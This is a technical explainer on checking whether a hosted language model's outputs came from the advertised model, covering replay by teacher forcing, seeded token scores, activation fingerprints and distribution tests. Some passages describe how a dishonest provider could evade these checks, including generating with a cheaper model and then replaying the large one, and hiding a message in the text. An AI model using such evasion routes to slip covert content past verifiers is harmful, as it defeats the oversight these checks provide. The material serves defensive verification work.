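Even repeatable results help less if the verifier has a different type of GPU. Cankaya replayed claims from an A100 on an H100 and compared the difference caused by each wrong setting with the difference caused by the hardware alone. In prefill, the wrong integer format produced a difference 26.7 times as large as the hardware's, and the wrong attention software produced one 10.5 times as large when averaged over both directions between the two chips. The wrong batch size produced a difference only 1.08 times as large, which was too close to the hardware's to detect. To check the batch size, a verifier needs matching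 hardware or a software emulator of the prover's chip.

### How often honest runs disagree

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large mixture-of-experts model, at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same, which is strong evidence that changes in batch size had caused the variation.

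Cooper and colleagues measured how common such divergence is on four sets of mathematics and science questions, also at temperature 0. Depending on the model and the question set, between 31% and 100% of questions had different answers on at least two of the three types of GPU. On a single type of GPU, changing the make-up of the batch altered up to 25% of answers.

Two honest runs can also differ because their prompts differ. The chat template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of answers differed between GPUs in a setup that otherwise showed no differences. A verifier should therefore compare the input tokens before attributing a mismatch to rounding.

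Comparing whole answers overstates how much honest runs differ, because one flipped token changes everything after it. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) instead counted mismatches at individual tokens. They generated 250 honest answers with each of four models in bfloat16, at temperature 1 and with a fixed seed. They then used a separate replay to check which token the seed should have produced at each position. The prompts came from real conversations, and answers had at most 512 tokens.

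| Model | Type | Tokens that differed | Answers with at least one difference | Average differences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Dense | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 0.55% | 79.2% | 2.46 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1.65% | 74.8% | 4.61 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 1.75% | 87.2% | 5.54 |

(A dense model uses all its weights for every token.)

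Qwen3-32B had a rate of differing tokens close to Llama's, but nearly twice as many of its answers contained a difference. This is partly because its answers were longer, averaging about 447 tokens against Llama's 209. Differences also came in clusters, so a verifier cannot treat the tokens of an answer as independent tests. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 4.61 differences per answer. If these had fallen at random, about 99% of its answers would have contained at least one, but only 74.8% did.

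Most mismatches occurred where the two best scores were nearly tied. Between 10% and 40% of tokens differed where the scores were closest, depending on the model, and fewer than 0.1% where they were furthest apart. The server handled one request at a time, so changes in batch size are an unlikely cause. Judging by the results of Qin and colleagues, generating an answer by decode and replaying it by prefill could be enough to produce such differences.

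The two mixture-of-experts models had three to four times the token mismatch rate of the dense ones, and more mismatches at wide gaps. Expert routing is a plausible explanation, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis because the four models also differ in developer and kernels. A verifier has to measure benign noise separately for each combination of model, hardware and software before setting a tolerance.

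## Why does the verifier feed in the claimed output instead of generating its own?

If the verifier gave the model the same prompt, seed and settings and let it write a long answer again, the new answer would usually differ from the original, even if the prover was honest. Rounding differences eventually change a token, and from then on the two runs are continuing different texts. In the Feynman experiment, for example, the answers first differed on his birthplace, and the later differences between them don't show that any run was faulty.

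*MarginGate* (2026), a paper on making a model's answer independent of the batch it is processed in, deals with this by discarding everything after the first difference. It compared requests run in batches of various sizes with a reference run. For two Llama models on three sets of mathematics and programming problems, between 0.32% and 0.59% of the remaining tokens differed.

This gives a clean error rate, but a verifier that used it would leave most of a long answer unchecked. At a rate of 0.5%, the first difference comes after about 200 tokens on average, so a check of a 2,000-token answer would typically cover only the first tenth. A dishonest prover could also run the advertised model until two tokens nearly tied, pick the second-ranked one, and write the rest with a cheaper model, because the verifier would excuse the first difference and ignore what followed.

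### Teacher forcing

The verifier avoids the problem by feeding in the claimed output. At each position, the model receives the prompt and the claimed tokens so far, and the verifier reads the model's prediction for the next token. The verifier then continues with the claimed token, even if the model predicted a different one.

Feeding in the claimed output is called teacher forcing, a technique from the training of recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. If the network continued from its own guesses during training, an early mistake could lead to more mistakes later in the sequence. The training program therefore replaces each guess with the correct element before the network makes the next one. In a replay, the verifier doesn't yet know whether the claimed output is correct and feeds it in only to keep the context the same as the prover's.

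Suppose the question is "What is Paris?" and the prover claims the six-token answer "It is the capital of France". On the verifier's machine, rounding has made "a" score slightly higher than "the" as the third token.

| Position | Claimed token | Verifier's own answer | Verifier's prediction after the claimed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It | It | It |
| 2 | is | is | is |
| 3 | the | a | a |
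| 4 | capital | city | capital |
| 5 | of | in | of |
| 6 | France | France | France |

The verifier's own answer differs from the claimed output at positions 3, 4 and 5, although rounding flipped only one token. The match at position 6 is weak evidence, because the model predicted "France" from different preceding text. With teacher forcing, only position 3 differs, and the verifier can see that the two candidates were nearly tied there. If the prover had changed the last word to "Italy", teacher forcing would reveal a mismatch at position 6, with a wide gap between "Italy" and "France". A comparison with the verifier's own answer would show the change only as a fourth difference, alongside the three that rounding caused.

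In symbols, for a prompt x and a claimed answer y₁, …, yₙ, the verifier computes

ℓᵢ = M(x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

for every position i, where M is the model and ℓᵢ is its list of logits, and compares the result with yᵢ. A flipped prediction at one position never enters the next calculation. Small rounding differences still carry over, because the model keeps intermediate values for every earlier token and uses them again later. *MarginGate* warns that these stored values could drift apart even while two runs output the same tokens.

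### How many honest answers match completely?

In the replays of Qwen3-32B by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, 0.55% of tokens differed, and the answers averaged 447 tokens. If every token had the same independent chance of differing, the share of answers without a single difference would be

(1 − 0.0055)⁴⁴⁷ ≈ 8.5%,

or about 21 of the 250 answers. The actual share was 20.8%, or 52 answers.

Part of the gap comes from varying lengths. Short answers are much more likely to match throughout, and they raise the overall share of complete matches by more than long answers lower it. If a fifth of the answers had 187 tokens and the rest ran to the limit of 512, the average would still be 447, but the formula would predict that 12% match completely. Even the most uneven lengths, with some answers almost empty and all the others at the limit, would raise the prediction to only 18%.

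Mismatches occur mostly at near-ties, and some answers probably contain many more near-ties than others, so the mismatches almost certainly cluster in certain answers. Answers with at least one mismatch had 3.1 on average, compared with the 2.7 expected if mismatches were independent.

If the verifier generated its own answer with Qwen3-32B and required identical text, it would reject about four in five honestly computed answers, because the two texts diverge from the first flipped token onward. With teacher forcing, the verifier feeds in the claimed tokens instead, so a typical answer has two or three mismatches to explain and more than 440 tokens that match.

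### One pass over the whole answer

The replay is also faster because the verifier already has every token of the answer. A service generating text cannot begin token 300 until it has chosen token 299, but the verifier can run the prompt and the answer through the model in a single prefill. The model's attention blocks each position from using later tokens, so this pass yields the same predictions as a step-by-step replay, apart from rounding.

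Prefill is faster than decoding because a GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every forward pass, and a prefill pass processes many tokens with one fetch. For Qwen2.5-32B at 16 bits per weight, each fetch is about 64 gigabytes. A GPU decoding a single request repeats the fetch for every new token and does little arithmetic each time. *A Shape-Adaptive Architecture with Disaggregated Quantization for Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) describes decode as limited by memory and prefill as limited by the speed of arithmetic.

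Estimates of the speedup vary widely. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of decode. Ong and colleagues write that validation can be up to 100 times faster than generation, but they cite earlier work on serving systems and give no timings of their own. The higher figure probably applies when a server decodes only a few requests at once. A busy service shares each fetch of the weights among a whole batch, which narrows the gap, so the lower estimate is safer for planning.

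The saving on a complete request is smaller still, because the service also processed the prompt by prefill. Cankaya cites an average of about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 answer tokens on OpenRouter. If a prefilled token uses one unit and a decoded token four, the service uses 5,400 + 4 × 600 = 7,800 units and the verifier 6,000, or 77% as much. For a 500-token question with a 10,000-token answer, the service uses 40,500 units and the verifier 10,500, or 26%. Teacher forcing therefore saves the most on models that reason at length before they reply.

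### The noise that prefill adds

Replaying a decode by prefill adds some numerical noise because the two can use different kernels, but the differences are usually small. Cankaya roughly ranked the sources of numerical difference by size and found that the number format had the largest effect, followed by the attention software and the GPU model. The choice between prefill and decode was among the smallest effects, along with batch size and tensor parallelism.

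Ong and colleagues generated answers by decode and checked them by prefill. The check accepted every honest answer across three language models, two types of GPU and three versions of the attention software, which shows that one set of tolerances can allow for the extra noise. But the researchers chose the tolerances after examining error statistics from these same experiments, so the results do not establish how often the check would reject new honest answers.

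The noise may be larger in models that replace ordinary attention. Gated DeltaNet, for example, keeps a running memory of fixed size instead of separate values for every earlier token. *ParaTTT* (2026) reports that processing its input in chunks gave the same top prediction as processing it token by token for 99.0–99.3% of tokens in bfloat16, although both methods compute the same function. To estimate benign noise, a verifier should therefore generate honest answers by decode and replay them by prefill, because comparing two prefills would leave out the noise caused by differences between decode and prefill.

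A prefill is not enough if the verifier has to match the prover's decode bit for bit, or detect a false batch size from its effect on rounding. The verifier must then repeat the decode one position at a time, replacing each prediction with the claimed token, as Cankaya's decode tests did. It must also reproduce the recorded batch sizes and the parallel layout of the decode.

Step-by-step replay is also necessary when a model's prefill only approximates its decode. *ParaTTT* describes such a model, whose layers update a small memory as they process text. Decode applies these updates exactly, one token at a time, while prefill approximates them in a few parallel rounds. On texts longer than those used in training, the results gradually diverge, and extra rounds only partly reduce the difference. A verifier that used prefill would be checking the answer against a different function from the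 one that produced it.

Decoding with forced tokens loses the speed advantage and takes about as much computing time as generating the answer did, so a verifier would normally reserve it for a small sample.

### Did the model write the text?

Teacher forcing shows what values the model assigns to a text, but not that the model produced the text. A prover could write an answer by hand or with a small model, then run the advertised model over it and report the internal values. A verifier that repeated the run would get the same values, apart from benign noise. Karvonen and colleagues call this kind of check a proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity". Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a provider that writes with a small model and uses the large one only for prefill.

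Karvonen and colleagues argue that such a prover gains nothing, since it still has to run the correct model over the text. But by their estimate of prefill speed, this would take only a third to a fifth of the machine time needed to decode with that model, plus the time to run the small one. Liu measured this attack and found that the saving can also be negligible. The saving presumably depends on the size of the small model and how busy the server is, so a verifier cannot assume that it will be too small to motivate a prover. A prover that aims to hide a message in the text has a reason to use the attack even if it saves nothing.

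The logits offer some protection, because the verifier will detect tokens to which the model gives a very low probability. At temperature 1, however, the model could have written a vast number of answers, and a competent small model will often write one that looks plausible.

A shared seed lets the verifier check the sampling as well. The verifier obtains the logits by teacher forcing, regenerates the random draws from the seed, and combines them to find the token that the agreed procedure should have picked at each position. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three possible alternatives. When they generated answers with the right model but the wrong seed, the verifier needed between 100 and 500 tokens to detect the error reliably.

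A small model might still propose the correct tokens. *FlashProve-Next* accepts this as a legitimate way to speed up sampling if every token passes the seeded check. The customer then gets the same text that the advertised model would have generated with that seed, so it doesn't matter which model proposed it.

At temperature 0 the verifier needs no seed, because each claimed token should have the highest logit, except in near-ties. Karvonen and colleagues studied five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each one 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 and replayed about 500,000 output tokens per company. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference model, while Silicon Flow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, as the company advertised.

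A test at temperature 0 can expose honest mistakes, but a dishonest host could run the correct model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one for everything else. The verifier therefore still needs a seeded replay to check ordinary traffic at higher temperatures.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding changes how the random draws select tokens, so an ordinary seeded replay would produce mismatches even when the server is honest. In the original method, the draft model proposes a token to which it gives probability p, and the large model gives the same token probability q. The server always accepts the token if q is at least p, and otherwise accepts it with probability q/p.

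Suppose the draft model gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "the" 0.4, while the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The server accepts a proposed "a" half the time, so "a" appears with probability 0.3. After a rejection, it draws from the tokens to which the draft model gave too little probability, which here means only "the". This adds 0.3 to the 0.4 from direct proposals, so "the" appears with probability 0.7. The output has exactly the large model's probabilities, but for a given seed the server may pick a different token than the Gumbel-Max trick would.

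Karvonen and colleagues propose logging how each token was produced, which would make a replay possible, but they have not tested this. The verifier runs the text through both the draft model and the large model by prefill to get p and q at every position, then calculates the claimed token's probability given the log and the seed. The draft model is usually small, so most of the computation is still one prefill of the large model.

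*FlashProve-Next* takes a simpler approach, in which the server accepts proposed tokens only until the first one that differs from the large model's seeded choice. Apart from benign noise, the finished answer is then the same as it would have been without a draft model. The verifier can therefore use an ordinary seeded replay, but the server cannot use the standard acceptance rule with p and q.

In either case, the record must specify the acceptance rule, because without an agreed rule a prover could excuse almost any poor token as an accepted proposal. Some services may use looser rules that accept more proposals. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such rules worsen results, particularly on security-critical tasks.

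Speculative decoding also affects rounding, because the large model checks several tokens in one pass. *SEIS* (2026), a paper on inference systems that improve their own code, used teacher forcing to test ordinary decode, which processes one token per pass. Because these tests did not cover speculative passes, the researchers captured another 464 sets of logits from passes with 8 or 16 tokens and compared them with logits from replaying the same text through ordinary decode. A bit-exact replay would need a log of how many tokens each pass contained.

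### Constrained output, tool calls and long conversations

A customer can require the answer to follow a schema, such as a form with a numeric field for age. Before drawing each token, the server rules out every token that would break the schema, which is called constrained decoding. If the verifier omits this step, it may predict a forbidden token and find a wide mismatch in an honest answer. The record therefore needs the schema and the exact program that converts it into a list of permitted tokens, so that the verifier can rebuild the list at each position from the claimed text so far. *FlashProve-Next* includes the conversion program in the provider's commitment. Karvonen and colleagues did not test constrained decoding.

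When a model calls a tool, the server inserts the result, such as a weather forecast, into the context before the model continues. The verifier must feed in this result but not score its tokens, because the model did not generate them. The record must therefore contain the exact returned text and show where it begins and ends. A dishonest prover could label its own additions as tool results to exempt them from the check, so the verifier also needs evidence of their origin, such as a signature from the tool's operator. *FlashProve-Next* treats tool results as a separate type of text, but it does not guarantee that they are true.

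In a long conversation, each new prompt includes earlier turns. If the server only appends to the transcript, one prefill of the final version can check all the model's answers. If it drops old turns or removes the model's hidden reasoning between turns, each answer had a different context and needs a separate pass. The record must contain the tokens the model received at every turn, including any hidden reasoning that shaped the answer. In *FlashProve-Next*, each response includes a commitment to the state of the conversation, and the next turn must build on that commitment, so the provider cannot silently drop or alter earlier turns.

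Evidence on long texts is limited. Karvonen and colleagues used answers of up to 512 tokens. Ong and colleagues went up to 2,048 and found that the rounding differences in the model's internal values grew moderately with position over that range. Cankaya's identical runs at about 120,000 tokens used the same hardware and settings each time, so they don't measure the noise between a long decode and its replay by prefill.

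## What should be compared: tokens, probabilities or internal activations?

After teacher forcing, the verifier can compare tokens, probabilities or internal activations. Comparing tokens requires nothing extra from the prover because the customer already has them, but a token shows only which candidate was selected. The probabilities show how close the alternatives were. The activations, the internal values from which the model computes its logits, reveal errors too small to change any token. To let the verifier compare probabilities or activations, the prover has to record them during generation and send them, or a summary of them, to the verifier.

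### Matching tokens under a shared seed

With the prover's seed, the verifier can work out which token it would have picked at each position and count how often the claimed token matches. Karvonen and colleagues found that honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B matched at 99% of positions. The rate fell to 97% when the server stored its values for earlier tokens (the KV cache) in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and to 92% when it compressed the weights to 4 bits. Even with the wrong seed, 76% of tokens matched, because at many positions one token is so likely that almost any draw picks it.

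In the mismatch count, a near-tie flipped by rounding counts the same as a token the model would hardly ever produce. Karvonen and colleagues' main score, Token-DiFR ("divergence from reference"), instead measures the size of each mismatch. It is derived from how the Gumbel-Max trick picks tokens.

For each candidate, the sampling program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and converts it into

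g = −ln(−ln u).

It then picks the token with the highest ℓ + T × g, where ℓ is the logit and T the temperature. The conversion gives every token exactly the chance of winning that the model assigns to it. To see why, let E = −ln u, which behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once per unit of time on average. Dividing the score by T gives

ℓ/T + g = −ln(E / w), where w = exp(ℓ/T).

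The highest score therefore belongs to the token with the smallest E/w, and E/w is the waiting time for an event that happens w times per unit of time. In a race between such events, each comes first with a probability equal to its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates:

p = w / (sum of w over all candidates).

This is the softmax formula, by which language models turn logits into probabilities.

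The seed fixes every g. If both parties use the same sampling settings, they add the same random numbers and can disagree only because their logits differ. Token-DiFR is the amount by which the verifier's own choice v beats the claimed token c:

δ = (ℓ_v + T × g_v) − (ℓ_c + T × g_c)

The table below uses invented numbers for one token position with three candidate tokens and a temperature of 1. The last column is for a measure described after the table.

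| Token | Logit | Noise g | Sum | Token-DiFR if claimed | Cross-entropy if claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 0.10 | 5.10 | 0 | 0.71 |
| B | 4.90 | 0.18 | 5.08 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| C | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 1.60 | 2.71 |

The verifier picks A. The prover's machine would pick B if the gap between the logits of A and B shifted by only 0.02, which is less than the spacing of 0.03 between neighbouring bfloat16 values of this size. It would pick C only if the gap between A and C shifted by 1.60, more than 50 times that spacing, so rounding is very unlikely to explain a choice of C.

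If the verifier's top-k or top-p filter has removed the claimed token, δ is infinite, so the verifier replaces it with a fixed maximum. At temperature 0 there is no noise, and δ is the gap between the two logits.

The prover sends only the answer, but it must use the agreed seed and sampling algorithm. vLLM already accepts a seed with each request. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an operator that keeps its seeds can have any logged request checked later.

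The formula for δ applies only to Gumbel-Max sampling. For servers that draw a single random number u per token, as the Hugging Face software does, Karvonen and colleagues propose adding a little normally distributed noise to u and calculating the chance that the noisy value selects the claimed token. This chance is reasonable if u fell just outside the range that selects the token, and almost zero if it fell much further away. For more complicated sampling algorithms, the verifier can add random noise to the 100 highest logits, run the sampler about a thousand times, and count how often the claimed token comes up.

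### Scoring a token without the seed

A verifier that does not know the seed can still ask how likely the claimed token was. Its cross-entropy is

−ln p(c),

where p(c) is the probability that the verifier's model gives to the claimed token. The prover again sends only the answer.

The drawback of cross-entropy is that it depends on the subject of the text as well as on any fault, because it is high wherever the model has several plausible continuations. In the last column of the table, even the correct token, A, scores 0.71 because B was nearly as likely. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a correct list of consecutive numbers has a lower cross-entropy than a correct list of random ones.

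This variation makes small faults hard to detect. Quantising the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits, which stores them in a coarser format, raised the average cross-entropy from 0.50 to 0.56, while the cross-entropy of individual tokens in honest runs had a standard deviation of 0.92. Token-DiFR scores in honest runs averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the 4-bit weights raised the average to 0.04 even without counting the tokens that the verifier's filters removed. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that cross-entropy needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as quantisation.

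Cross-entropy cannot detect a wrong seed, because another seed draws from the same probabilities. It responds strongly to temperature, and raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 moved the average to 0.62. However, a dishonest prover can make this kind of average match the expected value.

### Sending the probabilities themselves

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a method for checking whether GPU owners run the right model. It comes from Inference.net, a company that runs a network of independently owned GPUs. For each generated token, the GPU's owner, who is the prover, sends the 20 most likely candidates and their log probabilities. The software rounds the log probabilities to three decimals, stores only the differences between successive values, and compresses the result to 25–31 bytes per token.

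The verifier picks ten positions in the answer at random, recomputes the probabilities there, and keeps the candidates that appear in both lists. It then pools the values from all ten positions and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of the owner's values that are at most x, and G(x) is the same share for the verifier's values. The test converts D into a p-value, and the verifier accepts the answer if the p-value is at least 0.95.

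This p-value only measures similarity and does not have its usual meaning. If the two samples were independent draws from the same distribution, p-values would spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a cutoff of 0.95 would reject about 95% of honest owners. Honest owners pass because the two samples are almost the same numbers, computed for the same tokens, so D is close to zero. The test also ignores which value belongs to which token, so it discards some of the information the prover sent.

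Singh tested the method on Llama 3.2 3B with 10,000 prompts. Honest runs on two types of GPU had p-values above 0.999, compared with about 0.15 for an FP8 version and 0.006 for a model with a third as many parameters. These figures come from a vendor's blog post and cover only one small model.

The post also claims that the method catches owners who write with a cheaper model, because it checks positions inside the answer. It catches an owner who reports the cheaper model's probabilities, but not one who runs the advertised model over the finished text and reports those probabilities instead. Like other checks of stored internal values, it can show that the reported values are consistent with the text, but not that the advertised model generated the text.

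LOGIC needs no changes to serving software that can already report log-probabilities, but many commercial services withhold them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed eleven services in March 2025. Two returned log-probabilities for the top 20 candidate tokens, three for the top five, two for a single token, and four for none. It also found small differences in the log-probabilities of Llama 3 8B between GPU types and between versions of the same software, so comparing log-probabilities needs a tolerance too.

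### Encoding the largest activations

TOPLOC, the method of Ong and colleagues, compares activations from the model's last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this layer produces 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, every 32 tokens produce 262 kilobytes of activations, which TOPLOC replaces with 258 bytes.

Ong and colleagues keep only the largest activations because these are the most stable. A small activation often results from two large numbers nearly cancelling, so a rounding error in either can change it completely. The team compared the exponent of each value, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size, at the 2,048th generated token of 2,000 answers. The exponents were identical in the original run and the replay for 99.5% of the 128 largest values and 91.5% of all 4,096 values.

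The encoding works as follows.

1. After every 32 new tokens, the prover finds the 128 largest activations and notes the position and value of each.
2. Storing these directly would take 768 bytes, most of it for the positions. The prover instead computes the polynomial that passes through all 128 points, with the position as x and the value as y.
3. It stores the polynomial's 128 coefficients at two bytes each, together with a two-byte number needed for decoding.
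4. The verifier replays the text, finds its own 128 largest activations, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions to recover the prover's values.

With two points, the polynomial is a straight line. If the value at position 2 is 7 and the value at position 5 is 1, the line is y = 11 − 2x, and the prover stores only 11 and −2. The verifier enters 2 and gets 7, then enters 5 and gets 1. If its own second-largest activation is at position 3 instead, it gets 5, which probably won't match the activation there. To avoid rounding errors in the polynomial, TOPLOC treats the values as whole numbers and calculates with remainders after division by a fixed number, the modulus. The two extra bytes record a modulus for which all 128 positions leave different remainders.

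The verifier then counts the values whose exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it compares the mantissas, which hold the remaining digits. For bfloat16, the check fails if more than 90 exponents differ, if the mantissas differ by more than 10 units on average, or if their median difference exceeds 8.

With these limits, TOPLOC distinguished four language models in every test. It also detected three hidden system prompts and rejected 16-bit runs that the prover had presented as 32-bit. But the difference between FP8 and bfloat16 inference was small, and Ong and colleagues suspect that a verifier can detect FP8 reliably only by using the same type of GPU and attention software as the prover. They did not test compressed KV caches.

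### Projecting activations in random directions

Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, also summarises the last layer's activations, but each number in its fingerprint depends on all of them. The two parties use a shared seed to generate a table P with k rows and as many columns as there are activations. Each row is a random direction, perpendicular to the others and of length 1. If a is the prover's list of activations and â the verifier's, the two fingerprints are

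f = P a and f̂ = P â,

and the score is the distance between them:

d = ‖f − f̂‖.

The difference f − f̂ equals P(a − â), the projection of the numerical error. With k = 8 and 4,096 activations, projection reduces the squared distance to 8/4,096 of its original size on average. This average factor is the same whichever activations contain the error, so a large d still indicates a large error.

This applies the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984), which guarantees that random projections roughly preserve distances if k is large enough. Eight numbers give only a rough estimate, because the squared distance they produce typically varies by about half of its average value, depending on the directions. With 32 numbers, it varies by about a quarter.

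The prover has to modify its server to compute and store the fingerprints, but it doesn't have to share the sampling seed. However, the verifier learns nothing about the sampling. If the prover uses the right model with the wrong seed, temperature or filter settings, the activations still match, because both parties compute them from the same claimed text.

### How many tokens does each score need?

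Karvonen and colleagues compared the scores on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In each of nine configurations, they generated answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 prompts. The reference configuration used vLLM on an H200 GPU, in bfloat16 at temperature 1. Four other honest configurations changed the type of GPU, split the model across four GPUs, or replaced vLLM with Hugging Face's software. The remaining four each had one fault: 4-bit weights, an FP8 cache, a wrong seed, or a temperature of 1.1. The paper reports about a million tokens per configuration, though its detailed tables list between 380,000 and 810,000.

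The researchers averaged scores over batches of randomly chosen tokens and measured how well the averages separated faulty from honest runs. They used the AUC, the probability that a faulty batch scores higher than an honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They also calculated a stricter AUC using only cutoffs that flag at most 1% of honest batches.

The table gives the approximate number of tokens needed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it shows the smallest batch tested with a strict AUC above 0.99. The figures for the two smaller models come from a less exact summary by Karvonen and colleagues.

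| Fault | Token-DiFR, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B | Token-DiFR, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Activation-DiFR, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 100–500 | 100 | Cannot detect |
| 4-bit weights | 100–500 | 1,000 | 4 |
| FP8 cache | 1,000–5,000 | 10,000 | 16 |
| Temperature 1.1 | At most a few thousand | Not detected with 10,000 | Cannot detect |

The paper's headline figures for 4-bit weights are lower because they use the ordinary AUC. They are 300 tokens for Token-DiFR, where the strict AUC was 0.977, and 2 tokens for Activation-DiFR, where it was 0.985.

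The ordinary AUC can be misleading here. Activations cannot reveal a wrong seed, yet Activation-DiFR had an ordinary AUC of 0.87 for detecting one, while its strict AUC was 0.51. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their classifiers can detect differences in hardware, because the honest runs came from several setups and each faulty run came from only one.

Comparing activations requires so few tokens because every position provides evidence. A 4-bit model picks the right token more than 90% of the time. At those positions, Token-DiFR is zero and provides no evidence about the weights, but the activations still differ.

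Token-DiFR needs so many tokens that a verifier has to judge ordinary answers in batches rather than one at a time. A batch of 10,000 tokens holds about 17 answers of 600 tokens. The verifier may need more tokens than the experiments suggest, because the experiments drew tokens at random from many answers, whereas a verifier would usually check whole answers, in which mismatches tend to cluster.

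The fingerprint methods also differ in how many bytes they need per token. The next table shows the smallest fingerprint that detected an FP8 cache in batches of 32 tokens, with a strict AUC of at least 0.999. The verifier always used an H200.

| Model and prover's GPU | Activation-DiFR, bytes per token | TOPLOC, bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
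| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 | 7.25 | 32 |

The prover can store less than one byte per token on average because it keeps fingerprints for only a few of the 32 tokens. The comparison does not measure the performance of TOPLOC as published. It assumes one byte per stored number for both methods, whereas TOPLOC's own format uses two. It also stores 1 to 64 values at a time instead of TOPLOC's 128, and replaces the fixed limits with classifiers trained for each case. Random projections probably do better because they are also affected by errors in the many smaller activations.

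On a 600-token answer, the fingerprints in the first two rows add less than 400 bytes, while LOGIC's probabilities add 15 to 19 kilobytes.

### Why Qwen3-30B-A3B gave weaker results

Honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, differed from one another far more than those of the two smaller models. When the prover and verifier both used the reference setup, 99.9% of tokens matched. The match rate was about 97% when the prover used an A100 and 95% when it used Hugging Face's software. Both rates are below the more than 98% that the paper gives for honest runs in general.

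Some real faults produced smaller deviations than this honest variation. With an FP8 cache on the reference hardware, 96% of tokens matched, a higher share than in the honest Hugging Face run. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main analysis of this model because they considered the difference too large to accept as noise. When they included those runs, the FP8 cache became hard to detect, although 4-bit weights and wrong seeds were still detectable. They could not tell whether the expert routing or the software caused the variation.

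A temperature of 1.1 was undetectable even without the Hugging Face runs. It multiplies the random draws by 1.1 and leaves the calculation of the logits unchanged, so it changes only a few choices that were already close. In the worked example, the sums for A and B become 5.11 and 5.10, so A is still chosen. About 99% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens matched at the wrong temperature, more than in the honest run on an A100. Cross-entropy did detect this fault, because a higher temperature shifts the whole output slightly towards less likely tokens.

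Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug that, at 1% of positions, picked a token at random from the top 2 or top 32. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average Token-DiFR score did not detect the top-2 version, and cross-entropy was better at detecting the top-32 version. A variant that counts only the very largest Token-DiFR scores detected the top-2 version with 10,000 tokens.

When the verifier used the same GPU type, parallel layout and software as the prover, Token-DiFR detected all the misconfigurations in Qwen3-30B-A3B within a few thousand tokens. A verifier without matching hardware should also calculate cross-entropy, which takes almost no extra computation once the verifier has the logits.

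### A test on commercial services

Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR in their November 2025 test of five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. They first ran the model on their own machines in four versions: bfloat16, FP8 weights, an FP8 cache and 4-bit weights. They then replayed every answer with the bfloat16 version and compared each company's average score with those of the four versions.

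Groq's score fell between those of the bfloat16 version and the version with an FP8 cache, and Silicon Flow's was close to that of the version with FP8 weights. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher. The older chat template probably explains much of the difference for Cerebras and DeepInfra, but the study gives no specific explanation for Hyperbolic. Cross-entropy gave similar results, as expected at temperature 0, where tokens aren't drawn at random and the seed has no effect.

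Comparing complete answers would have been useless for this purpose. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services at temperature 0 and ran the same models on their own machines, and the outputs never exactly matched.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Customers who cannot obtain the seed can also test whether a service's answers follow the same distribution as the reference model's. They run the reference model on the same prompts and compare the two sets of answers, without replaying the service's run.

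Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers have the same token. They do this for pairs from the reference model, pairs from the service, and mixed pairs, and combine the three averages into a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = (average within reference) + (average within service) − 2 × (average between them)

When asked for a colour, the reference model might answer "red" or "blue" with equal probability, while the service answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.5, two service answers with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and one answer from each with probability 0.5. The MMD is therefore 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18, whereas equal distributions would give zero. To judge whether a measured value could be due to chance, the verifier repeatedly shuffles the answers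 between the two collections and recalculates the MMD.

The test detected quantised or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, in simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 deviated from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

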